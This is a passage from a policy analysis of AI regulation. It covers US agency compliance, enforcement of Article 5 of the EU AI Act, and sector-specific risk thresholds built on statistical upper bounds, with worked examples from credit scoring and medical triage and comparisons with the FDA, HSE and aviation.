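The rule had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, ended four uses and documented many others. But NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency still listed unfinished requirements for systems they had not withdrawn. If those lists were accurate, both agencies were breaking the rule, which requires them to stop using a noncompliant system unless they have a waiver.

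Reclassifying a use was an easier way to avoid the requirements. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may well have been correct, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that doesn't want to test a system has a motive to reclassify it whether or not the change is correct. Companies have the same motive when they assess their own systems under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

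Agencies needed waivers less often. FedScoop found only one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document search tool. The department did not class that tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies get used to the rule.

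The most worrying result is that five departments published no update. Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them from biometric data, had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had had a year's notice, and similar requirements under President Biden dated from March 2024. A department may have done the tests without publishing an update, and one that completed the form may have done them badly. Without an update, though, the public could not tell whether a system that the rule might bar was still being used legally.

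In this arrangement, the agency that wants to use a system also classifies it, tests it, reviews the results and grants any waiver. A health regulator judging a hospital's triage tool would at least be independent of the hospital. The American experience is therefore better evidence of how organisations respond to a deadline than of how well an outside regulator would apply the rule.

### Enforcement of Article 5

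Violating the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act carries the law's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, national authorities have been able to enforce these bans since 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply.

The later date of 2 August 2026 has caused some confusion. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission gained the power on that day to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. These powers are separate from the national powers over prohibited uses. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies on 1 September.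 If that report is correct, the letters concerned safety, security and copyright rather than the practices in Article 5.

No authority appears to have announced a fine or any other formal decision under Article 5 by early December 2026. A small national case could have gone largely unnoticed, but a large fine is unlikely to have.

One likely reason is that many countries were slow to prepare. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. Some of the others may have appointed an authority without appearing on the list, but a company or a victim there would have had trouble finding out whom to contact.

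Authorities can also use older laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission has already examined risks from generative AI under other EU digital laws and opened a formal investigation in January 2026. A data protection authority that objects to a face-scraping database can rely on the GDPR, which it has years of experience applying.

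The lack of decisions is weak evidence about whether the bans work. Companies may have dropped prohibited products before February 2025, in which case the law succeeded without any fines, or they may be using them where nobody has looked. To find out, an authority would have to inspect a sample of workplaces for emotion recognition, for example, including ones nobody had complained about.

The newest ban, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, may produce the first cases. It took effect on 2 December, and the maximum fines also apply to it (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Victims of deepfakes often see the images and can report them, whereas an employee may never learn that software has been judging her mood.

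## How critical levels would be set for each sector

Raman and colleagues recommend critical and intolerable levels for each sector, but they do not provide a rule for using them. The rule described here is an illustration based on their definitions, with invented numbers.

### A rule with three zones

For each use, the regulator sets a critical level and a higher intolerable level. It then compares both with the 95% upper bound on the risk.

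| Upper bound on the risk | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|
| Below the critical level | Allow the use |
| Between the two levels | Allow only supervised or limited use |
| At or above the intolerable level | Bar the use |

In the middle zone, a loan officer might have to review every refusal, or the bank might be allowed to use the model only for small loans. The bank would also have to record the outcomes, so that this limited use produces the missing evidence. Raman and colleagues leave room for such a zone when they write that crossing a threshold may call for stricter risk management instead of an immediate halt.

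Suppose a regulator worries that a credit-scoring model refuses creditworthy people in group A more often than in group B. The regulator sets the critical level for the gap between the two refusal rates at 3 percentage points and the intolerable level at 5. In a test, the model refuses 12% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 10% of those in group B. The 2-point gap is below both levels.

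If a and b are the two rates and the test includes n creditworthy applicants from each group, the upper bound on the gap is

U = (a − b) + 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n]

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed gap typically is from the true one. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed gap gives a one-sided upper bound at 95% confidence. With 400 applicants per group, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 2.2, or about 5.6 points.

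| Creditworthy applicants per group | Observed gap | Standard error | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 points | 2.2 points | 5.6 points | Bar |
| 4,000 | 2 points | 0.7 points | 3.2 points | Limit |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.4 points | 2.7 points | Allow |

The regulator bars the model after the smallest test, even though the best estimate of the gap is below the critical level. If the observed gap stays at 2 points as more applicants are tested, the regulator lifts the bar at about 590 applicants per group and the remaining limits at about 5,300. With more evidence, a model with a true gap of 4 points would end up in the middle zone, and one with a true gap of 6 would stay barred.

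The rule can also bar a good model. If a model wrongly refuses exactly 11% of each group, a regulator that tests it on 400 applicants per group will still bar it about 27% of the time. With 10,000 per group, this would almost never happen.

Large tests are expensive in lending because a bank can only see whether people repay if it lends to them, so it would have to lend to everyone in the test, including people the model rejects. With 5,300 creditworthy people in each group, the model would reject about 1,170 of them. If 40% of all rejected applicants default, the bank would make roughly 1,900 loans to people the model rejected and lose money on nearly 800. A large bank might accept that, but small banks would have to share a test.

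The same rule works for triage. If the levels were set at 1 and 3 serious harms per 1,000 uses, the regulator would bar the tool that caused no serious harms in 300 tests and allow supervised use of the one that caused two in 3,000.

### How other fields set their levels

The US FDA used a rule of nearly this form for diabetes drugs. In 2007 an analysis of earlier trials suggested that the diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks (Mezher 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). The following year the FDA told companies to compare the rate of heart attacks and similar events in patients taking a new diabetes drug with the rate in a control group. For approval, the upper bound on the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.8. A company whose drug had a bound between 1.3 and 1.8 could sell it if the benefits justified this, but would probably have to run a large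 trial afterwards to show that the bound was below 1.3.

If both groups in an evenly divided trial have the same number of events, the upper bound falls below 1.8 after about 45 events in total and below 1.3 after about 225. A company could therefore start selling with about a fifth of the events it would eventually need.

Mezher reports that by March 2020 none of the large trials had found an increased heart risk. The FDA then proposed to stop asking every company to rule out a specific degree of it. The decade of trials was defensible, though critics could call it unnecessary, because nobody knew in 2008 whether the drugs raised heart risk. A drug in the middle range could also reach patients while its maker investigated.

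Because the FDA's ratio compared each drug with a control, the agency also didn't have to decide how many heart attacks are acceptable. But relative levels can drift. If each new product is allowed to be 1.3 times as risky as the last, the fifth replacement could be 3.7 times as risky as the original. Raman and colleagues warn of this slippery slope when developers compare new AI models with existing ones, and argue that today's unmitigated risks do not justify similar risks from AI.

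Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, uses absolute levels. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit for risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for all but exceptional groups of workers, and at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

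These limits came out of public arguments about particular places. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. For accidents that could kill 50 people or more, HSE based its limit of one in 5,000 years on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the risk there, and ministers had judged it just tolerable after improvements. A lending regulator could likewise measure the gap in a scoring model already in use and ask legislators whether it is tolerable.

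HSE does not treat its limits as rigid and admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, construction workers had a risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The duty to keep reducing risk has more practical effect than the limit. HSE also warns that fixed limits can push regulators towards worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality. This warning also applies to upper bounds on risk, although they fall as evidence arrives, which may not happen with an imagined worst case.

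Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each degree of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these approximate figures in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Effect of a failure on people aboard | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
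| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

The last figure is partly arbitrary, though it looks scientific. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, starts from a target of one serious accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. It then assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and allows each a hundredth of the total.

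Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about 1,000 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, and the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof, because its assumptions may be wrong.

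This method does not transfer well to AI. Engineers cannot calculate a neural network's error rate from the reliability of its parts, and two copies of the same model will often make the same mistake. A nurse could serve as the independent second check, but the FAA says it is not feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, and nurses' errors are unlikely to be easier to predict. A health regulator that copied aviation's strictest numbers would bar every triage tool. The regulator needs levels that a provider can reach by testing, closer to one harm in 1,000 than one in a billion.

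### Changing the confidence instead of the level

A regulator can also vary how sure it wants to be. Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), calculated this for drug trials, and Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a revised version. A trial can lead to the approval of a useless drug or the rejection of one that works. The conventional limit on the probability of approving a useless drug is 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov and her co-authors look for the limit that minimises the expected cost of both mistakes. In simplified form, that cost is

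(chance the drug is useless) × α × (cost of approving it) + (chance it works) × β × (cost of rejecting it)

α is the probability that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the probability that an effective one fails. For a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. The economists estimated the harm from each mistake using American data on the burden of each disease.

In the 2015 version of the analysis, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug (α) is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. The limit is so high because pancreatic cancer is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in the analysis, so a patient loses little if the drug turns out to be useless. When researchers applied the method to ten cancer trials, the best limit was often far above 2.5% for terminal cancers without effective treatments, and below 2.5% for less serious cancers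 with several.

A drug must beat the control by 1.96 standard errors when α is 2.5%, but by only 0.59 when α is 27.9%. If the lending regulator used 0.59 instead of 1.645 in its formula, the upper bound after 400 applicants per group would fall from 5.6 points to 3.3, and the model would move from barred to limited use. A regulator therefore needs to publish its confidence level as well as its critical levels, because the outcome depends on both.

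Requiring a lower level of confidence makes sense where people have few alternatives. AI Consult, with its 6–7% probability of increasing treatment failures, would fail at 95% confidence but pass at 90%. Its patients often have no access to a doctor, which is a good argument for 90%. A borrower who can apply to ten other banks has less need of an untested model. The calculation is harder for lending because nobody has compiled data on the burden of wrongful refusals, as they have for disease.

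### The EU code of practice

The nearest AI rule in force is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, the code is voluntary but is the default way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

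A company that signs must describe how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For most risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or users get around the safeguards. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

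The company must then justify its decision to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

The safety margin has the same purpose as the upper-bound rule, because a less certain assessment should lead to a wider margin. But the code gives no figure for the margin or for the acceptable risk, so two companies could define their tiers differently, release equally dangerous models and both comply.

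Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the AI Act delegates key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to private companies. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the code requires risk tiers and quantitative indicators but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system. Some evidence suggests that companies do not consult widely when left to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for how it set its risk tolerance, after finding no sign that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept.

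A company that earns money from releasing a model should not have the final say on how much risk other people must bear. Letting companies set their own risk tiers, as the code does, still has advantages. They know their models best, and fixed numbers written in 2025 could already be obsolete. The AI Office can also compare the tiers that different companies report and ask the most lenient ones to explain theirs.

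The code offers little help with hospitals and banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the code's list of specified risks hardly mentions fundamental rights, so the code largely leaves out discrimination in lending. The code also covers only models, not the systems other firms build from them. Carey sees this as a blind spot because a system built on a risky model may avoid close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

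Credit scoring falls into a high-risk category, so its providers will have to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares this requirement with the middle region of the British framework, and the prohibited practices with the top one. The comparison suits high-risk systems better than prohibited practices, because a dangerous activity in Britain can leave the top region by becoming safer, which is impossible for most practices that Article 5 bans. Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for bias or loss of privacy, and leaves regulators and standards bodies to work out acceptable levels over time.

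### Harms without a unit

Deaths and wrongful refusals can be counted, but a loss of privacy or dignity has no obvious unit. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do, and Gil Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The award sets one person's compensation but doesn't determine how many such transfers a regulator should tolerate.

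Gil Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of pricing them. If those ranks are then multiplied by probabilities, the result can depend on the number assigned to each rank, even when the order of the harms stays the same. Suppose use A has a 10% chance of a moderate harm and use B a 5% chance of a severe one. If moderate counts as 2 and severe as 3, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.15, so A is riskier. If moderate counts as 10 and severe as 100, A scores 1 and B scores 5, so B is riskier.

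Aviation regulators set a separate limit on probability for each class of severity, so nobody has to decide how many injuries equal a death. A lending regulator could likewise set one limit for wrongly refused credit cards and a stricter one for wrongly refused mortgages. A limit on probability would not address the objections to emotion recognition or face scraping, so legislators have to decide directly whether to allow those practices.

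### Who sets the levels, and for what

A general language model might be used to summarise medical records, read bank statements and advise patients. Under a rule based on uses, a health regulator could bar it from triage while a banking supervisor allowed it to read bank statements, and each would need its own evidence.

Levels set separately can also add up to more risk than anyone would accept. Suppose a health ministry would tolerate 100 serious harms a year from AI in the country's emergency departments. If hospitals use 20 kinds of tool and each is allowed to cause 10 harms a year, the total could reach 200 without any tool exceeding its limit. Aviation regulators set a total first and then divided it. AI developers mostly assess one risk at a time, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that their criteria for the combined risk are often missing or only implied.

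For large-scale societal risks, Raman and colleagues propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms are, regulators set acceptable levels, and developers keep their models below them. This division is sensible, but a medicines agency has no special authority to decide how much discrimination a country should accept. The British example suggests that elected politicians should decide this for a few concrete cases, and regulators should then turn those decisions into numerical limits.

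Raman and colleagues also offer a good test of whether a level is clear enough, which is that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. Their own threshold for discrimination would probably fail this test because it refers to a "substantial" disparity. A limit of 3 points on the gap in wrongful refusals, with a stated confidence and a defined group of applicants, would be more likely to pass.

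### Gaming the levels

Clear numbers encourage a kind of manipulation that Gil Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. In the lending example, the bank could do this most easily by treating the better-off group worse. If it wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants in group B instead of 10%, the gap disappears, but it turns away 200 more people for every 10,000 creditworthy applicants in that group. The regulator therefore needs a second limit, on the overall rate of wrongful refusals.

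A bank could also check the results repeatedly and stop the test when they favour its model. A model with a true gap of exactly 3 points should get full permission only 5% of the time. If the bank calculates the bound after each fifth of the test and stops as soon as it falls below 3, the probability rises to about 13%. Medical researchers prevent this by fixing the size of a trial and the number of interim checks in advance, and a regulator could require banks to do the same.

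Outside auditors would help with both problems. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62–87% of surveyed experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release are effective. But auditors who depend on the provider for future work may be lenient, so the regulator should choose the auditors or at least assign them at random.

### Systems that change during the trial

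Borrowers may take two years to default, and by then the bank may have replaced its model several times. If every new version needed its own trial, no current model could qualify.

In lending, the test data can solve much of this problem. Because the bank lent to everyone in the test, it knows who repaid, whatever the model recommended. It can run a new version on the same applications and calculate its gap in an afternoon. The regulator would have to keep the repayment records secret and replace the data when the economy changes, because repayment during a boom is a poor guide to repayment in a recession.

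Replaying old cases is much less useful for AI Consult, because clinicians may respond differently to each new version. A regulator could require a replay for small changes and a short new trial for any change in what the clinician sees. The EU code makes a similar distinction for general models. It generally requires a new report for a material change in a model's capabilities or use, and companies must finish the report before releasing a deliberate change.

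### Sandboxes and temporary permission

A regulator that does not trust the evidence can allow a small amount of use and watch it closely. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. The provider faces no fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

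Outside sandboxes, Article 60 lets providers of the listed high-risk systems test them in real conditions for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Six months is long enough to test a triage system, since a department with 60,000 visits a year would see 30,000 patients and needs about 3,000 clean cases. It is too short to observe most loan defaults. A bank could test a system on small loans that fall due within the six months, although someone who repays €500 might still struggle with a mortgage.

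Permission can also depend on the number of people exposed. Suppose a regulator will risk at most ten serious harms at each stage of a trial. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the triage tool's rate of serious harm is about 1%, so the hospital may use it on 1,000 patients. If none of them is harmed, the bound after 1,300 cases is about 0.23%, and the next stage can include about 4,300 patients. After a second clean stage, the bound is about 0.5 per 1,000, half the critical level. A tool with twice the permitted rate of harm would injure about two patients in the first stage and nine in the second, so the trial would very probably expose the problem. If a nurse also assessed every patient, many of these injuries would be prevented.

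The EU code's example safeguards include a looser version of this method, in which a company first gives access to vetted users and then widens it as monitoring results come in. Raman and colleagues expect that making developers prove safety would encourage them to release models in phases.

Temporary permission tends to become permanent if officials can renew it without new evidence, as they can with the American government's waivers. A regulator could prevent this by letting the permission lapse unless the upper bound has fallen by an agreed amount. The hospital would also have to keep enough trained triage nurses to return to its old method the day the permission ends.

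Staged permission is more useful for triage tools than for credit scoring, because trial loans can supply the evidence about credit scoring while a bar is in force.
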